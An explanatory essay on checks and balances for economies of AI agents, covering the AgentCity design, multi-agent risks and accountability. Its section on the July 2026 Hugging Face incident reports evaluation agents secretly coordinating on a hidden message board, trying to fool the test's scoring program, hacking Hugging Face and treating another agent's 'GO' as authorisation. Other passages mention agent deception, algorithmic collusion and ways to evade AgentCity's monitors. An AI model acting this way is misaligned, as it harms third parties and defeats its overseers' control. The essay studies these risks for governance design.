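# Checks and balances for economies of AI agents

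## What is an agent economy, and why not simply make each agent safe?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent economy is a set of markets in which such agents transact with one another and with people. Companies have begun to build parts of one, and agents can already buy data from websites, bargain with other agents and post jobs for human workers. Often the agent on the other side of a deal serves the interests of a different principal.

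Most work on AI safety deals with one system at a time. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. Researchers who study agent economies doubt that this will be enough. Many of them turn to institutions such as courts and stock exchanges, which are lasting sets of rules, roles and means of enforcement that govern how participants deal with one another. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, follows the economist Douglass North and includes informal norms and conventions as well as formal rules.

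The proposals draw on two ideas from constitutional government. Separation of powers means that different bodies make the rules, carry them out and judge disputes. Checks and balances are powers that let one body block, inspect or correct another. Suppose an online marketplace for agents writes its own refund policy, holds the buyers' money and rules on their complaints. It has neither separation of powers nor checks and balances. If an outside arbiter takes over the complaints, the marketplace no longer judges its own conduct. If the arbiter can also freeze a payment before the marketplace releases it, the arbiter has a check on the marketplace.

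### How much do agents actually buy?

Nobody has a reliable count. x402, the most widely used payment channel built for agents, is a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and the Linux Foundation now looks after. It makes payment part of a web request. A program requests a resource, pays for it on a public ledger in a stablecoin (a crypto token that tracks an ordinary currency), and receives it. Tech Times reported in May 2026 that x402 had about 69,000 active agents by late April and had handled more than 165 million transactions, worth roughly $50 million in total.

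*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a September analysis from the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, counted roughly $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements on three ledgers, or about 26 cents each. It also concluded that most of the volume is not agentic and much of it isn't commerce. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reported a much smaller sum, about $15.0 million in "adjusted" volume over 109.6 million transactions since the launch in May 2025. The analysis firm Chainalysis found more than 138 million payments on one ledger alone, 87% of them no larger than ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. These counts cover different ledgers and filter them differently, so they can't be combined to measure growth over time.

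*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should read the settlement count as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture it. The figure of 69,000 agents is even less reliable, because Tech Times gave no source for it and an address on a ledger doesn't show whether an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person is behind it.

So the documented volume is at most some tens of millions of dollars worldwide in well over a year. Retail shopping has been slower. OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout from ChatGPT in March 2026, when, according to Tech Times, roughly a dozen of Shopify's millions of merchants had gone live with it. But Chainalysis reports that the median wait between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that people now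 set up wallets for this purpose. Still, the agent economy's present size would not justify the effort of building institutions for it, so the case for them rests mainly on how that economy may develop.

### One purchase, three agents

Suppose a restaurant owner tells her agent to buy forty oak chairs for at most €6,000, with delivery by the end of the month. Her agent hires a trading firm's sourcing agent. The sourcing agent finds a cheap manufacturer and hires a third agent, run by another company, to check that the manufacturer is a real business. The third agent confirms that it is. The chairs arrive on time, and a month later the owner reads in the newspaper that the manufacturer uses illegally felled timber.

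Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. Someone who acts for another person, the principal, has their own knowledge and interests, and the principal can't watch everything or write down in advance everything she wants. The owner would have paid more to avoid stolen timber, but it never occurred to her that she had to say so. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the same gap in how developers build AI. Contracts between people always leave something out, and so does the reward a developer uses to train a model. An agent may pursue its objective very efficiently while nobody knows exactly what that objective is.

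Delegation widens the gap. The third agent was asked only whether a company existed, which it answered correctly, but the rest of the owner's wishes never reached it. The sourcing agent may earn a commission on each sale, which gives its firm a reason to keep questions few. The owner has an agreement only with the first agent's provider and may not know that the other two agents took part. Unintended errors also add up along the chain. If each of three agents does what its client meant 95 times in 100, and their errors are independent, all three do so about 86 times in 100.

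It is hard to say which of these agents was unsafe. Each of them did roughly what its own client had asked.

### Built or grown, sealed or open

How much such failures matter to everyone else depends on how the agents' markets connect to the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. People may design a sandbox economy deliberately, for example to run safe experiments, or it may grow by accident as more people adopt agents. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox affect the world outside, and vice versa.

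Project Deal, an experiment that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in April 2026, is close to the designed and sealed corner. According to Tech Times, 69 employees each got a budget of $100, and agents trading for them in an internal marketplace closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Employees with more capable models got better deals, but the sums were so small that nobody could have lost much money. In the opposite corner is an economy that nobody planned and that has no borders, which in practice means AI agents taking part in the ordinary human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading there unless somebody acts.

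Their warning example is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden and severe market collapse usually blamed on automated trading programs. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could affect people who had never used an agent. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so a human supervisor will often be too slow to step in, and the guardrails have to be in place beforehand.

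A fully sealed agent economy would be useless. For example, an agent that cannot book a real hotel room can't help someone who needs one. The paper instead considers partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with supervised exchange into ordinary money. But how permeable the economy is depends on everyone who decides what their agents may access, not on a single company or regulator. A firm that walls off its own agents bears the whole burden of doing so, while the economy around it stays about as open as before. The paper gives this collective action problem as a reason to expect the accidental, open kind of economy by default.

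### A general intelligence made of parts

Several of the same researchers have a second reason for wanting barriers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task humans routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if general ability first appeared in a group of agents, none of which had it alone. They call this possibility the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

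The paper's worked example is a financial analysis. Agent A receives the task and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends, and A writes the summary. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. The paper argues that economic pressures favour many more such groups. A top model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and common communication standards let the specialists find and hire one another. These groups could also include human workers, if agents set the goals and hire people only for the narrow tasks the agents can't do.

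A developer can test a single model for safety before releasing it, but nobody releases a patchwork. It might grow gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, a program that divides tasks and sends each part to the right agent. Because there may be no clear moment when it arrives, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable, tightly connected clusters in the record of which agents deal with which.

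This is still conjecture, and its weak point is that part of the argument rests on the limits of single models, which keep changing. If one model becomes general first, the patchwork won't be needed to reach general intelligence. The argument from cost would still hold, since a cheap specialist stays attractive even when an expensive generalist could do the job, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that there will be large networks of agents whose combined abilities nobody has tested.

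### How well-behaved agents make a bad group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, all of which can occur even when no agent is defective.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together. For example, two agents serving one family might both book the hotel, or each might leave the booking to the other.

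Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and fail to reach an arrangement that would have been better for all of them. Hadfield and Koh describe how this could happen in bargaining. It has long been known that a principal can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to settle than she is. She can only do this to a limited extent with human negotiators, but she could in principle set an AI agent's preferences directly. If every principal chooses a stubborn agent, talks collapse and both sides lose the value they would have shared, even though each agent served its principal faithfully.

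Collusion is cooperation where the rest of society needs competition. In repeated pricing experiments, independent algorithms have settled on prices above the competitive level, and Hadfield and Koh also cite real-world evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms explore too little. In a model of financial trading, an algorithm tries an aggressive move, loses money through bad luck and avoids that move from then on. Once all the algorithms have learned to avoid it, none of them competes hard. They do this without communicating, and inspecting any one of them would reveal a program that had learned caution from experience.

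Shared mistakes are a separate problem. Suppose everyone shops through agents that sometimes misjudge what their principals want. Hadfield and Koh note that prices would still reflect what people want if each buyer is too small to move the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But agents running on the same model make the same mistakes. A slight bias towards one marketplace, repeated across a million shopping agents, shifts demand and therefore prices.

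Making individual agents better could prevent some of these problems. In at least one study of pricing algorithms, forcing the algorithms to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. *Distributional AGI Safety* includes the safety of single agents as one of its four layers of defence, alongside market design, monitoring and regulation. But an owner can fix only her own agent, and her competitors may profit from leaving theirs as they are. Hadfield and Koh cite an extreme version, a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which some machines tend to multiply faster than they should and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from sound ones. The faulty machines take over, and production for humans falls to zero. Real markets are a long way from that model, but it is not unusual for them to reward the wrong participants because customers can't tell them apart.

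### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The main real case of AI agents going wrong as a group comes from a test. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation, in which each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. To measure what the models could do, it ran them without many of the safeguards it puts on its public products. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents went on to discuss were among those 198.

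METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents that should not have been able to communicate began working together. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models; two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave notes for each other on an internal service they all shared. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and agreed on conventions for using shared equipment, such as the words HOLD and VETO. One agent became an organiser and, by METR's estimate, sent about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

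Most of this effort went into finding a general way to fool the program that scored the exercises. It escalated on 11 July, when agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for clues about the scoring program. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The attack gained them nothing, because the check they were trying to beat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

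METR judges that the agents together reached milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some of them sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. Agents also gave each other's instructions more weight than they should have. OpenAI recounts that one agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this for authorisation and went ahead. Several agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics, but this did not stop the others from continuing the intrusion.

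OpenAI's staff had warnings about the agents' message board. One team saw activity on it in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the security team rebuilt the affected service after an outage. The rebuild happened to wipe the board, but the leaders of that response did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI resumed its evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

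The incident is limited evidence about agent economies. It took place in a test environment, with no prices and no principals with rival interests. One company owned all the agents and could switch everything off, and one internal model drove most of the activity. Agents with different owners might cooperate less readily, but they would be harder to stop. The incident also doesn't clearly show safe agents forming an unsafe group, because many of these agents were trying to cheat before they met. A later result from OpenAI's own testing favours making each agent safe. When the company put the model into the setup it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. METR also reports limits to its inquiry. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that METR relied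 heavily on AI tools it describes as often unreliable.

### Making a breach impossible, or punishing it

OpenAI had a rule that its agents must not communicate, and it tried to enforce the rule with technical barriers. The research literature calls this approach "regimentation", which means designing a system so that the forbidden action is impossible. If the restaurant owner's agent pays from an account that holds €6,000 and allows no overdraft, it cannot spend €7,000, however cleverly a seller manipulates it. A sanction leaves the action possible but imposes a penalty once someone detects the breach, as when the trading firm forfeits a deposit because the chairs turn out to be pine.

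Prevention acts before a rule is broken, so nobody has to notice the violation in time. But it suits only rules that a machine can check before an agent acts. A machine can check a spending limit this way, but not a ban on collusion, because each price in a collusive market looks like an ordinary price. Prevention also fails if agents get through the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did through previously unknown flaws.

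Sanctions can cover vaguer rules, but they require a way to detect violations, an identifiable culprit and something the culprit can lose. Törnberg points out that penalties are hard to apply to agents because they can be copied, replaced or run under changing identities, and concludes that accountability has to rest on the identifiable people or organisations that operate them. On the message board, METR found "recruiter" agents that looked for others with little budget left for their own task and pressed them to run the risky experiments, telling at least one that its score was lost anyway. The threat of a failed test could not deter an agent in that position, but a fine on its operator might have, if someone could identify the operator.

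## How would power be divided among agents, software and people?

In March, Ruan (2026) proposed in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that an agent economy should divide power among three branches, as many national constitutions do. In April, Ruan and a colleague published AgentCity, a more detailed design in which AI agents write the rules, software carries them out and people act as judges. AgentCity is the most literal proposal for applying separation of powers to AI agents, but it has mostly not been built.

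### The logic monopoly

The proposal starts from the complaint that developers today typically build agents to plan, carry out and evaluate their own work. In the chair purchase, the sourcing agent decided how to look for a manufacturer, picked one and judged that the search had gone well. Ruan calls this combination of powers a "logic monopoly".

AgentCity applies the term to agents as a group. Suppose the sourcing agent's firm adds another agent to check that agent's work. No agent judges its own work, but agents still control everything from the plan to the final verdict, and no person can follow it all. Adding more agents doesn't end this wider monopoly, just as objections from some of OpenAI's agents didn't stop the others from attacking Hugging Face.

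Ruan supports the diagnosis with tests run by other researchers. In the Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on AI agents, mixed attacks succeeded an average of 84.3% of the time across ten scenarios. In a simulated economy named La Serenissima, 31.4% of the agents deceived others during crises, although nobody had rewarded them for it. These results show that agents are easy to hijack and sometimes deceive, but not that separating powers would help. An attacker who can hijack an agent at work can presumably also hijack its vote.

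The March version was much more elaborate. It ran agents inside hardware enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that outsiders can't read or alter, and sent disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court organised through a blockchain. It also had more than sixty specialised institutions, derived from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. AgentCity drops most of this, leaves enclaves for later and has people judge disputes.

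### What the agents may legislate

AgentCity has three tiers of rules, all written as smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that carry out agreed terms automatically. Foundational contracts set out who may take part and what the economy is for. Meta-contracts set procedures, such as how agents vote and how adjudicators reach a decision. People write both, and agents cannot change them. Agents legislate through operational contracts, each of which covers a single job. They decide how to split the job into tasks and give each task a budget, a deadline and a quality threshold.

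So the agents' legislature is more like a committee drawing up a project plan than a parliament, and the phrase "agents write the law" overstates their power. The agents can't change the voting rules, invent a new type of contract or decide how quickly a bad reputation fades.

Four AI "clerks" run the procedure. The Registrar admits participants, the Speaker runs debates, the Regulator publishes performance data and checks compliance, and the Codifier turns an approved plan into a contract. A separate contract lists what each clerk may and may not do.

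### Forty chairs before the legislature

Suppose the restaurant owner takes her order for forty oak chairs to AgentCity and deposits her €6,000 there. An agent proposes a plan, written in ordinary language, to find a manufacturer, check it, place the order and arrange delivery. At least five agents must sponsor the proposal before it can go further.

Then the agents deliberate. The Regulator publishes data on past performance, and the agents take a straw poll as a baseline for checking whether the debate changes anyone's ranking. They debate for up to three rounds, speaking in random order, and must give their reasons. The Speaker has to keep minority proposals on the ballot.

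At least 60% of the agents must vote, and each ranks all the plans. The software compares the plans in pairs, and the plan that wins the most pairings is approved. Suppose nine agents vote on three plans. Four rank the cheapest plan first, three rank a plan that checks the timber's origin first, and two rank a plan with faster delivery first. If only first choices counted, the cheapest plan would win. But if the two fast-delivery voters prefer the timber-check plan to the cheapest one, the timber-check plan beats the cheapest by five votes to four. It wins overall if it also beats the fast-delivery plan. If plans tie, the one whose worst defeat was narrowest wins.

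In the fourth stage, an automatic constitutional review, the software checks that the plan stays within budget, respects the separation of the branches and puts the tasks in a workable order, and that agents with the right abilities exist. Then the Codifier fills in a contract template with the approved terms. In the last stage, the software compares each value in the contract with the plan and rejects the contract if anything differs. If a task such as "arrange delivery" is still too big for one agent, the whole process starts again for that task, with a share of the original budget.

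The constitutional review would also have passed the cheapest plan, because none of its four tests concerns stolen timber. Separating powers makes instructions harder to ignore, but it protects the owner's unspoken wish only if an agent happens to raise it and wins the vote, or if people have already written it into the economy's mandate.

This is also a lot of procedure for a job involving only forty chairs. AgentCity predicts that the benefits start to outweigh the overhead somewhere between 20 and 50 agents.

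### Seven stages of work

Agents now bid for the tasks. The claim that software executes is a little loose, since agents and their tools do the actual work. The software decides when each task may start, whether its result counts and when the agent gets paid. Each task goes through seven stages:

1. Orchestrate: the software confirms the agent's identity and owner, and compares a digital fingerprint of its code with the registered one.
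2. Invoke: the agent does the task, for example finding a manufacturer. Any payment or other step with economic consequences has to pass through the contract.
3. Commit: before anyone evaluates the result, the agent submits a fingerprint of its activity log. If it alters the log afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.
4. Guard: two scoring programs compare the agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour. A large deviation freezes the task, as does exceeding the limit of 40 tool calls or 120 messages.
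5. Verify: the method depends on the task. Software can check an exact calculation. For a classification, three agents might do the same task and two have to agree. A person reviews anything subjective.
6. Gate: the software tests the output against safety conditions and blocks it if it fails.
7. Record: the software stores the outcome, updates the agent's reputation and queues the payment.

If a task fails, the agents can legislate a new plan, up to three times per job. For example, if the manufacturer can't be verified, the sourcing agent may not pick another one unless the change goes through the legislature.

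### Who can stop whom

The human branch is the Override Panel, a group of adjudicators who can freeze work, order penalties and amend the constitution. They work from a record that another branch compiles, so they don't control the evidence on which they rule. The main checks in AgentCity are these:

| Who acts | What they can stop | How |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A plan | Rejects a plan that breaks a constitutional limit, or a contract that differs from the approved plan |
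| Software | A task | Freezes unusual behaviour, rejects unverified work and blocks unsafe output |
| Adjudicators | A plan | Withhold the signature that a high-risk contract needs |
| Adjudicators | A task | Keep it frozen, cancel the whole job or veto the result |
| Agents | Work outside the plan | Approve a contract that fixes which tasks the software may start and pay for |

The checks in AgentCity are lopsided. The agents cannot overrule the adjudicators, and the software enforces whatever constitution the adjudicators leave in place. Apart from procedural limits such as a minimum quorum, only fellow adjudicators can restrain an adjudicator. This may be sensible if the aim is to keep people in charge, but it makes the system closer to supervised self-management than to a government of three equal branches.

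### What a public ledger reveals

The designers' case for putting all this on a blockchain rests on what an outsider can see. They picture the services in a job as points and the connections between them as links. A link might mean that one service calls another or passes data to it. Inspectability is the share of these links that a particular person can see:

inspectability = links the person can see ÷ all links

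If 10 of 40 links are visible to the owner, inspectability is 0.25. The remaining 0.75 is the gap.

In a larger example from the designers, a job with 50 services, each depending on three others, has 150 links. An auditor who spends five minutes on each link needs 12.5 hours, which is longer than most such jobs would last. Four jobs running at once would take 50 hours to audit, though they might all finish within two hours. If half the services belong to another company, the designers estimate that inspectability falls to about 0.5. That figure assumes the auditor can see a link only if she can see the service at one particular end, such as the one that makes the call. If the services are linked at random, the figure is about 0.75 when seeing either end is enough and about 0.25 when she needs to see both.

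The designers also describe the audit burden as combinatorial, meaning that it grows much faster than the system itself, but their own formula doesn't support this. With three dependencies per service, doubling the number of services only doubles the number of links. The burden would grow faster than that only if the number of dependencies per service also rose. Their argument is strongest for links that another company keeps hidden, because extra auditors can't help with those.

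In AgentCity, a public contract records every link, so anyone can see which service does which task, in what order and under what limits. If the owner in the chair example read the contract, or paid someone to read it, she would learn that a third agent took part and that its only task was to confirm that the manufacturer existed. She might also notice that nobody was checking the timber.

The ledger doesn't show what happens inside a service, because the service runs on ordinary computers elsewhere and the ledger holds only a fingerprint of its code. A matching fingerprint proves that the code hasn't changed since its owner registered it, but code that was malicious from the start will also match.

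An inspectability of 1 also covers only recorded links. AgentCity's monitors couldn't apply its limit of 120 messages to a channel like the OpenAI agents' message board if they didn't know it existed. The designers explicitly assume, but haven't shown, that everything of economic significance passes through the contracts.

Faster transactions may make agents' dealings even harder to see. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a blockchain network for agents from the two designers of AgentCity. Agents dealing with each other for the first time would use a shared layer, where an exchange takes between half a second and two seconds. Pairs that deal often could open a direct channel, where an exchange takes less than a tenth of a second, and settle at periodic checkpoints. If AgentCity ran on such a network, the public ledger would not show each exchange within a channel.

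Ruan and Zhang make a reasonable case for a public ledger when strangers deal with each other. A newcomer can check an agent's reputation without having to trust whoever compiled it, and five agents working on one job can arrange for either all of them or none of them to be paid. Ruan and Zhang accept that closed groups can do much of this without a blockchain. The network has not been deployed. Its target capacity is 300,000 to 500,000 transactions a second, but they expect current technology to limit it to between 10,000 and 100,000. They also leave for later any disputes about whether a service was good enough, such as a buyer's complaint about wobbly chairs, as opposed to disputes about whether the software followed its rules.

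### Limits the designers concede

AgentCity assumes the four clerks can be trusted and doesn't analyse what would happen if one turned hostile. It does examine the Codifier's role in some detail, because a corrupt Codifier could hide a back door in a contract. Automatic checks would catch crude tampering, such as a missing access control or a task that the agents never approved, but not an extra condition buried in otherwise correct code. Only a human reviewer could find that, and AgentCity estimates the chance at 30 to 50%. So if the Codifier and its compiling tool were both compromised, a hidden back door would survive at least half the time. These figures are estimates, not measurements, and they assume reviewers with a computer science degree and ten hours of training.

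This danger seems inconsistent with the rest of the design, where the Codifier only fills in a template and has no discretion over the contract's logic. If that were strictly true, a back door would have little room to exist unless somebody had corrupted the template. The designers describe the Codifier both ways, and its risk depends heavily on which description a builder follows.

Small coalitions may also go undetected. The software looks for agents that rank plans suspiciously alike, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The planned test uses five agents that submit identical rankings, which the designers acknowledge is the easiest case to detect. Agents that agree only on their first choice, or that cooperate only on the most valuable votes, would be much harder to find.

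Even the easy case gets difficult when there are few plans. There are only 120 ways to rank five plans, and 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. If every agent voted at random, about 166 pairs would submit identical rankings in a single vote. Honest agents built on the same model will tend to agree more often than chance, so a detector based on similarity could flag many of them wrongly.

A malicious service might also disable the mechanism meant to freeze it. The ledger takes roughly a quarter of a second to six seconds to confirm an action. During that time, AgentCity relies on a local copy of the freeze mechanism, which runs in the same environment as the service.

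In the designers' worst case, the adjudicators are corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. The agents pass harmful contracts, the software enforces them and nobody intervenes. The designers conclude that the system needs at least one honest branch. But software can be honest only in the sense that it works as designed, and here it does so while enforcing harmful contracts. In practice, the honest branch has to be the agents or the people.

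### An experiment without results

AgentCity's designers registered their predictions in advance, which is good practice, but the April version contains no results from the main experiment. In that experiment, 200 agents share a limited pool of funds and try to complete 250 tasks, grouped into ten milestones, over 200 rounds. Of these agents, 60% have cooperative personalities, 25% are self-interested and 15% are hostile. The designers compare four configurations:

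- Baseline has no rules or contracts.
- Emergent gives agents norms through written instructions.
- AgentCity-Structural adds legislation and enforcement by contract.
- AgentCity-Full adds financial incentives and simulated human judges.

Each configuration runs ten times from different random starting points, for a total of 40 runs. Halfway through each run, the designers add 15 hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc. At the same time, they remove 20 agents with good reputations and declare one finished milestone a failure. A second experiment varies the population from 50 to 1,000 agents but compares only the Baseline and Full configurations.

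The designers predict that the full system will complete more than 80% of the milestones and that agents without governance will complete fewer than 40%. They list 25 hypotheses in all and state what would refute each one. As of the April version, they had not chosen the main language model and had run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. They report that these pilots reproduced the conflict between private and common interest that the experiment needs.

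Even good results would leave the main claim uncertain. The step from Structural to Full adds judges and financial incentives at once, so an improvement could come from either. No configuration puts the same contracts and penalties under one authority, so the experiment could show that enforced rules work better than no rules, but not that dividing the power made a difference. The judges are also programs that follow fixed rules, so they will be more consistent than people. With ten runs per configuration, the main comparisons can reliably detect only very large effects, of about one and a half standard deviations.

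The designers' broader thesis is that if every agent answers to its owner, the agents together will come to serve what people want. The pricing algorithms that Hadfield and Koh describe cast doubt on this. An owner whose agent has learned to keep prices high may see no reason to correct it. The thesis assumes that most owners act in good faith, but high prices harm customers, who don't own any of the agents.

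Both designers belong to the NetX Foundation, and Ruan presents the NetX blockchain and its \$NETX token as the basis of the future agent economy. That gives them an interest in concluding that agents need institutions on a blockchain. AgentCity can run on any ledger compatible with Ethereum, a widely used public blockchain, so the design doesn't tie its users to NetX. But outsiders should run the experiment too. Ruan says the March paper is a working draft that hasn't been peer reviewed.

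### Four actors instead of three branches

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes dividing power across society rather than within one system. It treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. This is based on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and trading shares, and doesn't depend on whether they are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

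Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that lawmakers keep treating AI as a kind of thing they already know. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats it partly as a product, partly as infrastructure and partly as an intermediary. They compare this to Bitcoin, which US authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when they regulate trading. Each way of classifying AI brings its own rules and leaves something out. Privacy law modelled on online platforms lets a person contest a decision about herself, but it does little about a system that changes what a whole society reads.

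They map how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. They favour many overlapping centres of authority, as in a federal state, over a single regulator. They assume a liberal democracy with a market economy and leave other political systems for separate study.

AgentCity's three branches include agents, software and individual people, but leave out the company that trains the agents' model. They also leave out the state, even though timber, for example, counts as stolen only because a state has made laws about forests. The organisation that writes the foundational contracts has a great deal of power before the first vote. In a four-actor analysis, it is an enterprise that needs its own checks.

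But treating an AI system as a separate actor could help its owner shift blame onto it. When a retailer's pricing agent gains influence over a market, for example, the retailer has gained that influence. Törnberg's view that accountability must rest on identifiable people and organisations looks safer in such cases. Treating AI as a fourth actor is more useful where no single owner controls the outcome, as in a large network of agents from many companies.

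### Where the constitutional analogy breaks

The comparison with government partly holds. A cheat who wants to push through a bad chair order in AgentCity has to get past a vote, automatic checks and possibly a human reviewer. Without these, one corrupt agent would be enough. The rules are also public and set before any dispute arises. In one respect the software is better than civil servants, who can forget a rule or take a bribe to ignore it.

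Constitutions also rely on the motives of the people in office. James Madison, defending the new American constitution in 1788, expected officials to resist encroachment by other branches because they wanted to protect the powers of their own. Software has no such ambition, and AgentCity's agents earn money by completing tasks, which gives them little reason to defend the legislature's powers.

The branches also share members. The agents that vote on a plan can then bid for the work in it, so they may favour plans that suit their own skills. The adjudicators can amend the constitution they apply. They also approve spending from a treasury that pays their fees and receives half of the fines. In the designers' example of a mature economy, fines supply about \$31,000 of the treasury's \$51,000 monthly income. The adjudicators' fees come to only \$125 a month, so the temptation is small at first,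 but it would grow with the fees.

A more basic problem is that AgentCity gives one vote to each agent, not to each owner, so an owner can gain votes by running copies of an agent. To discourage this, it requires a refundable deposit for every agent, worth about \$2.50 in the prototype. Five copies, enough to sponsor a proposal, would tie up \$12.50. The designers don't claim that such sums would protect real money, and they suggest a deposit of 10% of a job's value for serious use. That would make extra votes more expensive, but rich owners could still afford more of them. The register would show how many agents an owner had registered in their own name, but not those registered under borrowed names.

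Finally, separate branches are useful because they are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. But in AgentCity, one language model could power the agents that propose a plan, vote on it and check the work, as well as the Codifier that writes the contract. The designers calculate that if three checkers each have a 50% chance of noticing a subtle fault, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) if they err independently, but only 50% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. The designers want to use models from several companies, which should help as long as those models fail differently. Human judges are a different kind of check, but they may need AI tools to read the logs, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face incident.

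## Who answers for what an agent does?

Dividing power among agents, software and people may stop some bad decisions, but when an agent causes harm, somebody has to answer for it. An accountability chain is a record that links an agent's act, through every delegation, to a person or organisation that answers for it.

Suppose a toy importer tells its agent to get its stock records moved to a new system. The agent hires an agent belonging to a self-employed data contractor. To finish sooner, the contractor's agent copies itself and gives the copy half the work. The copy logs in to the system of the warehouse that stores the toys and deletes the order records of a garden retailer that uses the same warehouse. The retailer loses \$50,000. It has no contract with the importer or the contractor and has never heard of either. Assume that a human worker who carelessly did the same thing would owe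 the retailer damages.

Getting from the deleted records to someone who pays takes four steps:

1. Identify the agent. Which program deleted the records?
2. Bind it to a principal. Whose program was it?
3. Record each delegation. The importer's agent hired the contractor's agent, which passed half of the work to its copy. Without a record of both events, nobody can tell on whose behalf the copy was acting.
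4. Assign the loss. A legal rule decides who pays, and how much.

Software can do the identifying, binding and recording, if somebody sets it up before anything goes wrong. Assigning the loss is a legal choice.

### Identifiers, bindings and certificates

Today the warehouse's log might contain only a login token, a string that proves a program has permission to use an account. If the importer's agent passed its own token to other agents, the deletion will look like the importer's act. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that such tokens work for one service at a time and can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses are also unreliable, because they can change and several users may share one.

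Chan and colleagues propose three tools. One is the agent ID, a unique identifier for an agent instance (an agent running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools). Cryptography has to protect the ID, or other programs could claim it. Suppose the contractor's agent has the ID C, and its copy has the ID C-1 and a note that C created it. An investigator could see from the log that C-1 deleted the records, and trace the copy back to C. The ID would also help anyone who had to report the incident or undo the deletion.

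Identity binding connects an agent to the legal identity of a person or other entity, such as a company. Somebody authenticates the identity, as a bank does with a new customer, and then links it to the agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to number plates, which connect cars to their drivers through a registry. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the contractor's name and release it only when someone has good reason to ask, much as internet providers can identify their customers in a criminal investigation.

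A certificate is a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work, that somebody vouches for. Certificates might have helped the importer's agent choose a more careful contractor. But a certificate is only as reliable as the body that issues it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

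These tools also carry risks for honest users. Attackers could use an ID to pick out valuable agents, learn which websites they visit and plant malicious instructions there. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, might be unable to do so. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

These tools would lead the retailer to the contractor and the importer, but they wouldn't make either of them pay. Which one has to pay would depend on the law.

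### The case for registration

Hadfield and Koh argue that an economy of agents will need a legal system of identity and registration, as the human economy does. Human identity is partly a legal invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects so it could tax and conscript them. In ancient Athens, a man had to register in his father's village unit before he could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with them.

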